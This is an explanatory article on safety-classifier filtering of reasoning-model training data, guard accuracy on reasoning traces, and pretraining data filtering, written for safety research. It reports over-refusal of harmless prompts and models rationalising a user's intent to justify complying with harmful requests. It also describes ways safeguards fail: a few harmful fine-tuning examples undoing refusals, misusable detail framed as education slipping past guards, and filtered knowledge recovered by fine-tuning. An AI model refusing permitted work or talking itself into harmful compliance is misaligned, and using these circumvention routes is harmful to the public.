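# Filtering Training Data for Reasoning Models with a Safety Classifier: What It Changes and What It Does Not

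## What is safeguard-model filtering, and where does it come in training?

Safeguard-model filtering is a way of preparing training data for a language model. Developers collect prompts, have a model write responses, and pass each response to a separate classifier, called a safeguard model or guard, which labels it safe or unsafe. They discard the unsafe responses and train on the rest. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice of guard. The method is a form of content-level filtering, meaning that it keeps or drops examples based on their content, regardless of how training on them changes the model.

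The same classifiers can also screen a deployed chatbot's live traffic. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system-level defences, which surround a model with input and output filters, from model-level defences, which change the model itself. Screening live traffic is a system-level defence, while filtering training data is part of a model-level defence. Because that filtering happens before deployment, it can affect the deployed model's behaviour only through the trained weights.

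### Reasoning models, traces and answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a response as a trace followed by an answer, and characterises a long trace more by its pattern than by its length. Such a trace branches to try different routes, backtracks, corrects errors and splits a problem into smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 displays its trace, while OpenAI kept the traces of its o-series models hidden.

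A model's reasoning trace and its answer can differ in safety. For example, the model may work through how to do something dangerous and then decline to help. Jiang and colleagues labelled the traces and answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately on one set of harmful requests, and found that 22.4% of the responses paired an unsafe trace with a safe answer.

Reasoning usually comes late in training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally train it to reason, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate another reasoning model's traces. This last stage can weaken the model's refusals. Jiang and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter R1 model with the Llama model DeepSeek built it from, using 350 selected prompts. A judge model rated the R1 model's response less safe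 in 45.7% of cases and safer in 32.3%. Developers typically use filtered data after the model has learned to reason, in a further, fairly short round of training meant to restore safe behavior.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

That further round is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and training adjusts the model's weights to make *y* more probable given *x*, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a reasoning model, *y* normally includes the trace, so the model learns to imitate a way of reasoning as well as a conclusion. The trace can take up much of the example. Responses in the dataset that Jiang and colleagues built average 1,049 tokens, compared with 250 in a comparison set written by older, non-reasoning models.

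In distillation, one model (the teacher) generates the training responses and another (the student) trains on them. Jiang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter R1 model as teacher and two R1 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as students. In self-distillation, teacher and student start as the same model. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generate all the training responses from a frozen copy of the student.

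### The pipeline, step by step

Most versions of the method follow the same order.

1. Collect prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The harmless ones are there to preserve the student's general helpfulness.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the teacher.
3. Score each prompt and response together with the guard. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, define a guard's full task as predicting three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses or complies. Filtering relies on the label for a harmful response.
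4. Drop what fails. The rule varies. Lee and colleagues keep any response that passes, whereas Jiang and colleagues sampled five per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed.
5. Fine-tune the student on the surviving pairs.

Lee and colleagues write the quantity that the student minimises, averaged over prompts and teacher responses, as

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\varphi(x,y)=1\}$$

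Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the response, and $\varphi$ is the guard, which returns 1 for "safe". The bracketed term is 1 when the guard passes the pair and 0 otherwise, so a rejected response adds nothing to the sum. Training does not directly penalize harmful text, though such text may become less likely as a side effect of the student putting more probability on the responses that passed.

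*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a question about killing a Python process (a running program) with one about killing a person. Suppose a developer puts both questions into the pipeline and samples two responses to each.

For the harmful prompt, one response has a trace that identifies the request as one to hurt someone, and an answer that refuses it. The guard labels this response safe, and the developer keeps it. The other response describes methods of hurting someone. The guard labels it unsafe, and the developer drops it. The student then trains on the refusal but not on the methods. If both responses had described methods, the dataset would not have included the prompt, and the student would have learned nothing from it, even though the teacher had handled it badly.

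For the harmless prompt, one response has a trace that identifies a software question and an answer that gives the command for stopping the program, and it passes. The other response misreads the word "kill" and refuses, but it very likely passes too, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. A guard used this way removes harmful responses but leaves overly cautious ones in the data, unless the developer also uses the refusal label.

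Filtering tends to remove more examples with harmful prompts than with harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues began with 12,500 prompts of each type and ended with 8,591 plainly worded harmful prompts and 11,056 plainly worded harmless ones.

### Why developers filter

Cost is one reason to use a guard model. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of generating all their responses, about 258 million tokens, at roughly $200. With five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, the set contains 250,000 long texts, far more than a research group could pay people to read. A guard model labels them without supervision.

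The filter also works independently of the student model. It doesn't need the student's weights or repeated samples from the student during training, so one filtered dataset can be used to train many students. Lee and colleagues used data that Jiang and colleagues had made for R1 models to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a different family. Guard models are somewhat interchangeable too. When Lee and colleagues filtered their self-generated data with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard 3, the average of four unsafe-response and over-refusal rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell only slightly, from 5.05% to 4.86%.

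### How researchers measure the result

The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content, as scored by a judge. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Others report its complement, the share of safe responses. For instance, Jiang and colleagues report that 36.4% of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's responses on one benchmark were safe, which is equivalent to a harmful compliance rate of 63.6%.

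Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test prompts, recur in this research.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. It includes a classifier that detects whether a response exhibits the behaviour.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongReject, a set of 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all with answers that a person can check. The original scoring gives a refusal zero and any other response the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. Souly and colleagues wanted to correct earlier evaluations that had counted anything short of an explicit refusal as a success, including incoherent text.

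*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which is mainly a training set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs. It includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and adversarial wording. Adversarial prompts imitate jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Researchers who use WildJailbreak as a test mostly use the adversarial harmful prompts. Jiang and colleagues drew both their training prompts and 250 of their test prompts from this collection, so those test prompts were probably similar in style to the ones their student models were trained on.

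XSTest measures the opposite failure, over-refusal, using 250 safe prompts that a good model should answer, though they resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. XSTest is needed alongside the other three tests because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on those. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, though papers on filtering often report results only for the safe ones.

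A benchmark's name identifies the prompts but not necessarily how the responses were scored. Lee and colleagues score responses to the StrongReject prompts with Llama Guard 3, so their "StrongReject" figure is the share of responses that Llama Guard labels unsafe, and does not measure how specific or persuasive those responses are. The choice of judge can greatly affect the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw one attack's measured success fall from 96.0% to 2.7% when they changed the evaluation procedure. Even purpose-built judges disagree. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six of them on the same 400 human-labelled responses and found F1 scores, which combine missed harms and false alarms, from 81.2% to 92.5%.

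Measured success rates also depend on the cut-off at which a graded judge's score counts as a success. On 272 human-labelled responses from reasoning models, Jiang and colleagues found that StrongReject's judge matched the human labels 85.3% of the time at any cut-off from 0.125 to 0.5, but only 71.3% of the time when only a perfect score counted as harmful. The number of attempts per prompt matters too. On a 60-prompt subset, 35.3% of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model's responses were safe, but all five of its responses were safe on only 15.0% of the prompts.

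The most reliable comparisons are therefore those within a single paper, before and after training, with the same judge and sampling rule. Figures from different papers can still agree when the methods are similar. Lee and colleagues report a harmful rate of 63.58% for that same R1 model on StrongReject, almost exactly the rate that Jiang and colleagues' figure implies. Both groups used a version of Llama Guard as judge.

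### Safe text, safe behaviour and sound reasoning

The phrase "safe training data" conflates three questions: whether the training text is safe, whether the trained model behaves safely, and whether it reasons well about harm. Filtering checks only whether the text is safe, and it does so imperfectly because guard models mislabel some responses. Liu and colleagues measured an average F1 score of about 65% for Llama Guard 3 across five tests of labelling harmful responses.

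A student model can become less safe after training on data that a guard model has approved, so its behaviour needs to be tested separately. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SafeChain, a dataset in which every response had passed Llama Guard. The model's harmful compliance rate on StrongReject rose from 8.31% to 41.21%. Llama Guard 3 was the judge in that test, so the increase can't easily be explained by the filter and the judge using wholly different definitions of harm.

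A low harmful compliance rate also does not establish that a model reasons well. Lee and colleagues tested DirectRefusal, a method that trains on refusals with the same fixed trace in place of real reasoning. On the smallest Qwen3 model, it cut harmful compliance on StrongReject from 66.45% to 11.82%, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%. A student model that refuses most questions like how to "kill a Python process" has probably learned to refuse with little consideration of what the user is asking for.

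## What does the classifier see in a reasoning trace, and what does it miss?

A guard is usually a small language model fine-tuned to label text. It takes in a prompt, a response and a list of harm categories. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions given to Llama Guard. They list fourteen categories, including violent crimes, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, followed by the conversation. Llama Guard labels only the assistant's last message, as "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is unsafe, lists the categories violated.

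WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model with thirteen categories, outputs separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. A harmful prompt sometimes gets a response that is harmless but isn't a refusal. These examples are hard to interpret, and a filter that uses only the response-harm label keeps them.

The guard bases each verdict on a score, typically the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". The developer can choose the threshold above which a score counts as unsafe. A lower threshold raises the catch rate (the share of harmful responses the guard flags) but also raises the false-alarm rate (the share of safe responses it flags).

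An F1 score describes a guard at only one threshold, so guards with similar F1 scores can behave very differently at another. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared a small guard that outputs only labels with one that writes out its reasoning first. Their F1 scores were within two points, but with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the label-only guard caught 44.8% of harmful text and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank examples by score. A developer who wants to lose very little safe data should check how much harmful text a guard catches at a low false-alarm rate.

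Some guards offer the same choice through an intermediate label. Li and colleagues trained a guard, also called ReasoningShield, to output "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". On a test of ordinary answers, the guard caught 88.0% of the harmful answers when the middle label counted as unsafe, and 83.0% of the answers it flagged were harmful. When the middle label counted as safe, it caught 72.0%, and 96.4% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

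### Fixed categories and written policies

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard output labels directly, using categories that their developers chose before training. They work less well for a developer whose rules differ from those categories. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports an average F1 of 0.832 for WildGuard on standard safety benchmarks, but 0.604 on DynaGuard, a test that includes custom rules such as a ban on financial advice.

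Other guard models generate reasoning before they output a label. To build GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write reasoning for about 127,000 labelled examples, then trained Llama models to produce such reasoning followed by the three labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also reason before labelling, but they base that reasoning on a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use.

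Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a guard more accurate. Sreedhar and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on the standard benchmarks and from 0.845 to 0.878 on custom policies. Single-sentence reasoning did as well as long reasoning on the standard benchmarks, but less well on the custom policies. Na ran a similar comparison on a smaller Llama model and found no gain on standard benchmarks (81.35% with reasoning, 81.42% without). When Na sampled the guard's reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Reasoning probably helps most when the policy is unfamiliar.

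Guards that follow a written policy still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% accuracy for the larger model on a test that counts an input as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every one of several policies. The model OpenAI started from scored 32.5%. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that its own guard is slow and expensive to run. Slowness is a smaller problem for filtering a dataset than for screening live traffic, but filtering with the guard is still expensive.

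### Scoring the answer, the trace or both

The developer of a reasoning model must decide which text the classifier should score. Scoring only the answer gives the classifier the kind of text it was trained on, but lets unsafe traces into the training data. Scoring the trace and answer together produces a single score for a long text that may end in a refusal. The developer can also score them separately and keep the example only if both pass, which is stricter and discards more examples.

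Scoring only the answers is risky because reasoning traces tend to be less safe than answers. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave harmful prompts to DeepSeek's R1 and its 70-billion-parameter version, then used GPT-4o to judge the traces and answers with the same instructions. The table shows the percentage judged safe.

| Harmful prompts | R1 answers | R1 traces | R1-70B answers | R1-70B traces |
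|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (policy violations) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The last row shows how much an answer-only filter could let through. R1 gave a safe answer to 33.2% of the jailbreak prompts but wrote a safe trace for only 18.9%, so at least 14.3% of its responses had a safe answer but an unsafe trace. At least 43% of the traces kept by such a filter would be unsafe by GPT-4o's judgement.

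Zhou and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In the first, the model works out harmful content, realises near the end that the request is improper, and refuses. For example, when asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, R1 went through phishing and attacks on suppliers before declining. In the second, the model notices the problem early and looks for a safer way to help, mentioning related but fairly general information as it does so. The researchers consider this second kind less serious. A strict trace filter may discard both kinds of trace, even though the second contains some of the caution a developer would like a student model to learn.

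The harmful part of a trace can be hard to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningGuard*, observed that harmful steps mostly appear in the middle and later parts, often surrounded by safe text, after the model has identified the malicious intent. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces that earlier annotators had rated harmful or partly harmful. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful instructions, the five sentences before the trace turned harmful contained neither safety language nor an excuse for complying, though a warning may have come much earlier. For a guard, a warning near the start is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the trace, and there is often no signal just before the harmful turn.

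### How accurate are guards on traces?

Guards trained on ordinary answers usually do worse on traces. Li and colleagues collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, about half of them unsafe, and had three experts label each one. On outputs from Grok 3, Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 56.9% for answers to 44.4% for traces, and WildGuard's fell from 67.3% to 53.4%. But on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama Guard 3 scored about 30% for both.

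The same group then built a larger test, ReasoningShield-Test, with 2,200 human-labelled examples from eight reasoning models. These are F1 scores, in percent, for telling safe traces from unsafe ones:

| Guard | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 72.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 80.1 | 66.0 |
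| GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| ReasoningShield (3B) | 91.8 | 81.4 |

The two Llama Guard rows show that a newer guard isn't necessarily better for this purpose. ReasoningShield leads on open models partly because Li and colleagues trained it on traces from the same four models. The test also counts vague hints at a harmful method as unsafe, a rule that ReasoningShield learned in training and the other guards may not share. The commercial column is the fairer comparison, though its traces come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer models may write differently.

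A guard model that reasons can still score lower on these traces than one trained on them. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version averaged 80.6%, while a much smaller version of ReasoningShield averaged 89.6%. At one billion parameters, GuardReasoner scored 78.7% and ReasoningShield 87.5%. Both of these smaller guards start from the same Llama model and have similar training stages. Since they differ mainly in training data, ReasoningShield's training on traces is the most likely explanation for its higher score.

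Splitting a trace into pieces also helps. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens, ran each guard on every window, and marked a trace unsafe if the guard flagged any window. Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 50.7% to 76.7% and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. However, the guard has to run once per window, and each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of safe windows, independently, it would reject nearly 10% of safe traces that were ten windows long.

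Length is only part of the difficulty, because the existing guards also miss unsafe traces that are short. The Claude traces in the smaller study averaged 228 tokens, and among those of 128 tokens or fewer, the guards caught between 4% and 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues found that Claude often presented the unsafe material as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse.

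### How much harmful data gets through?

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 responses, of which 10% are harmful. The guard catches 85% of the harmful ones and wrongly drops 3% of the safe ones.

- Of the 100 harmful responses, the guard removes 85 and leaves 15.
- Of the 900 safe responses, it removes 27 and leaves 873.
- The developer keeps 888 responses, and 15 of them, or about 1.7%, are harmful.

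About a quarter of what the developer threw away (27 of 112) was safe. In general, if *b* is the share of responses that were harmful to begin with (the base rate), *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the harmful share of the kept data is

$$c=\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

The harmful share of the kept data depends heavily on the base rate. The table gives this share for the hypothetical guard and for a weaker one that catches only half of the harmful responses and has the same 3% false-alarm rate.

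| Harmful before filtering | Harmful after, catch rate 85% | Harmful after, catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 6.2% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 34.0% |

High base rates of harmful responses are realistic when a weakly aligned reasoning model answers harmful prompts. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model had a rate of 63.6% on StrongReject, and at that rate the better of the two hypothetical guards would leave a dataset about 21% harmful. Using a safer teacher can therefore reduce the harmful share of the data as much as using a better guard.

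Jiang and colleagues require all five responses to a prompt to pass, which changes the error rates. If all five are harmful and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that all of them pass is 0.15 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 13,000. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a framing that gets one response past the guard will probably do the same for the other four. In the worst case, the chance stays at 15%. With a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the rule would also reject about 14% of prompts with five safe responses.

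The developer sees only how many responses the guard rejected. In the invented example that is 11.2%, which is close to the true 10% only because the missed harms and false alarms nearly cancel out. With the weaker guard and a base rate of 50%, the developer would see 26.5% rejected and might conclude that most of the problem was gone. To work out the real figure, the developer needs the guard's catch rate and false-alarm rate on their own traces, which requires people to label a sample that includes some traces the guard passed.

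The harmful examples that remain are the ones that the guard has difficulty classifying, such as misusable details presented as education. That style therefore makes up a larger share of the student's training data than of the teacher's output.

### What a perfect label would still leave out

Even a safety classifier that made no mistakes about harmful text would not show whether the reasoning behind a safe answer was sound.

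Take another invented case, in which a user asks how to read a former partner's messages without her finding out. The model produces two responses:

- In one, the trace identifies the request as secret surveillance of another person. The answer declines and explains why.
- In the other, the trace takes the user to have lost his own messages while changing phones. The answer explains how to restore a backup of his own phone.

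Neither response helps anyone spy, so a perfect guard passes both, and the student trains on both with equal weight. Under Li and colleagues' labelling rules, a trace that fails to understand the intent of the query is "safe". This rule is reasonable for judging text, because such a misunderstanding gives a malicious user nothing, but the trace is more doubtful as a training example. The student practises reading a request to spy on someone as an innocent technical question, and on a similar request the same habit could lead it to give instructions that work.

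The refusal label would catch this case, since the second response doesn't refuse. For harmful prompts, a developer could keep only refusals, but that would also discard good responses that steer the user towards something legitimate. A model can also refuse for a bad reason. If the model had concluded in its trace that reading messages on any phone was technically impossible, and had refused for that reason, the guard would correctly label the response a harmless refusal, even though the model's reasoning had missed what was wrong with the request.

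A developer might instead use a guard to label the reasoning itself. Kakkar and colleagues tried a version of this with sixteen labels for what a sentence does in a trace. One is intent rationalization, in which the model assigns the user a benign motive to justify helping. A filter for harmful text can miss such a sentence because it may contain no harmful information, even though intent rationalization is part of self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way into complying with a harmful request. What a sentence does also depends on what follows it, so "This activity is illegal" is real caution before a refusal but an empty disclaimer before instructions.

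These labels are much harder to get right. Methods that use a model's internal activations had F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, and 0.25 to 0.50 with all sixteen labels. A small Llama model that Kakkar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task reached 0.64. The methods judged each sentence separately, so using the rest of the trace might improve them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced most of the reference labels, and people checked only a small part of them.

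Even a sound trace may not be the reason for a safe answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a test that sampled eight traces per prompt and used each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same safety label throughout. Some of those prompts were probably so clear that the model needed little thought. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 models usually refuse when their trace concludes that a request is unsafe and comply when it doesn't. That pattern fits equally well whether the trace drives the decision or the model decides in the first few sentences and the rest of the trace follows from that.

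## When does removing harmful content make a model safer?

Even an imperfect guard can be worth using, because a handful of explicitly harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on 330 different harmful instructions in eleven categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm. The table shows the percentage of responses to which GPT-4, as judge, gave its highest harmfulness score.

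| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five weight updates on Llama 2. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about eleven kinds of harm, so both models must already have had most of the relevant knowledge, and the fine-tuning got them to use it.

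A filter could have stopped this attack, but only with a good enough classifier. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful answers, OpenAI's flagged 21%, Perspective 17% and Detoxify 27%. Even Detoxify would have left 73 harmful answers in the training set, many more than the attack needed. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score, so a stronger classifier could have removed every one. Keeping the harmful examples and mixing in 100 refusals was a weaker remedy. It lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

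### Fine-tuning with and without the filter

Later experiments varied the amount of harmful data and measured the model's behaviour with and without a filter. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed school maths problems with harmful prompts and harmful answers. They tested the model on harmful prompts that were not in its training data, and a separate classifier judged the responses.

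| Harmful share of the data | Harmful responses, no filter (%) | Harmful responses, Llama Guard 3 filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 71.3 | 1.5 |

The filter preserved the model's existing safety but added very little to it, since the filtered results are all close to the 2.2% that clean data gave. Maths accuracy was one to three points higher with the filter at every share of harmful data.

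The number of harmful examples seems to matter as well as their share. Ham and colleagues held the share at 10% and enlarged the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose from 100 to 250. Without a filter, the harmful rate rose from 16.2% to 63.2%, though the larger datasets probably also meant more training steps. With the filter, it stayed below 5%. A developer should therefore consider the number of harmful examples a guard misses as well as the percentage. A dataset of 50,000 examples with a harmful share of only 1.7% would still contain about 850 harmful examples.

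These results are close to a best case for filtering. Ham and colleagues had tuned Llama Guard on BeaverTails, the same collection that supplied the harmful prompts. The filter also appears to have used only the prompts, and requests for help with a crime are easy to tell from maths problems.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, ran a similar test with different data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 explicitly harmful question-answer pairs, then asked it 100 harmful questions and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered data raised the success rate from 4% to 98%. Filtering the data with Llama Guard reduced it to 7%, but OpenAI's moderation tool reduced it only to 75%. Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure, but GPT-4.1's harmfulness ratings of the same models followed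 the same pattern.

The 75% result suggests that a filter which catches only part of the harmful data may prevent little of the damage. In another test by Hu and colleagues, with 1,000 training examples and no filter, the success rate was 95% when 10% of the data was harmful and 97% when 90% was. In that setting, a guard that cut the harmful share from 90% to 10% would have lowered the success rate by only two percentage points.

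The damage also depends on the kind of harmful data. When Hu and colleagues instead used 100 examples from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, the success rate was only 16% without filtering and 11% with Llama Guard. The first collection probably did more damage because it consists of direct questions with fully compliant answers. A weakly aligned teacher produces similar data when it answers harmful prompts.

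Filtering does not always help, even against explicitly harmful data. When Ham and colleagues replaced the maths problems with general instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, the filtered model gave harmful responses 46.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model also scored much higher on AlpacaEval, 67.9 against 32.7, so it may have become more compliant with all requests. Harmless-looking data can weaken refusals in this way, and content filters struggle to flag it, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out.

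All three groups used ordinary chat models and simulated a customer uploading harmful data to a fine-tuning service. Their findings should partly carry over to reasoning models, because training on a weakly aligned teacher's compliant answers to harmful requests would probably do similar damage, and a good safety classifier can remove most of those answers.

### Withholding knowledge

Developers can also filter much earlier, in the pretraining data. They remove documents on a dangerous topic and train a model from scratch on what is left. The aim is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, whether or not it would refuse requests for it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Refusals offer little protection there because ten examples can undo them.

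In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and they kept their useful abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how long the ignorance created by filtering lasts under attack. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. On one test of threat-related biology, in which the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models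 did no better than chance, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored the knowledge in those models, but not in the filtered ones.

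Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a less durable effect in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Their study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Protein models learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do, and someone with bad intentions might use them to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on the full data and on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

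The effect was measured by comparing the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on 31 viral datasets by 0.124 in the largest model and by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter one, but did not lower it significantly in smaller models. Filtering matters more for large models because they would otherwise have learned more from the viral data. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral correlation by 0.196 without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins the gain was about 0.23 either way, so the filter preserved the models' ability on those proteins.

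The effect differed greatly between virus families, which the average does not show. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and no other family showed a clear decline. It fell by only 0.018 for the influenza family, so a developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained almost nothing on this measure.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took about a third as much computation.

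The language models' resistance looks less impressive by the same measure. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full fine-tuning attacks costs about $50 in computing time. The data is a bigger obstacle, because the biology texts and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost over $200,000 to create, whereas most protein sequences are public. Pretraining filtering therefore protects best where the removed text is hard to find or write.

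### Knowledge and willingness

To give real help with a harmful request, a model has to be willing to answer and has to know enough for the answer to work:

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{complies})\times P(\text{answer works}\mid\text{complies})$$

Filtering pretraining data lowers the second factor. Developers who filter responses before fine-tuning are trying to lower the first, or at least keep it from rising.

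Training has different effects on a model's knowledge and on its willingness to comply. Suppose a company removes every document that contains the combination of its safe. A model trained on the rest cannot give the combination except by a lucky guess, and later training on cooking questions will not change that. But that later training can make the model more willing to reveal the combination if it ever learned it, because compliance is a general disposition and every helpful answer about cooking gives the model more practice at doing what a user asks.

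Filtering can remove harmful knowledge from a model without stopping the model from using that knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Someone who gave such a model a search tool could therefore get around much of the filter's protection.

O'Brien and colleagues also looked at models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and earlier work had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for propensities such as toxicity or attempting to comply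 with harmful requests, which don't require such knowledge. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ten fine-tuning examples changed behaviour across eleven categories.

The boundary is blurry because many abilities lie between a single fact and a general disposition. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model, using data the filter would have allowed. Evidently, some of what a model needs to predict mutations in viruses applies to proteins in general. In describing joint research on filtered biology models, the data company Scale AI also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

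A harmful compliance rate mostly measures whether a model is willing to answer harmful requests, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model that is willing to answer but lacks the knowledge may give confident instructions that do not work, and a guard model used as the judge could still label them unsafe.

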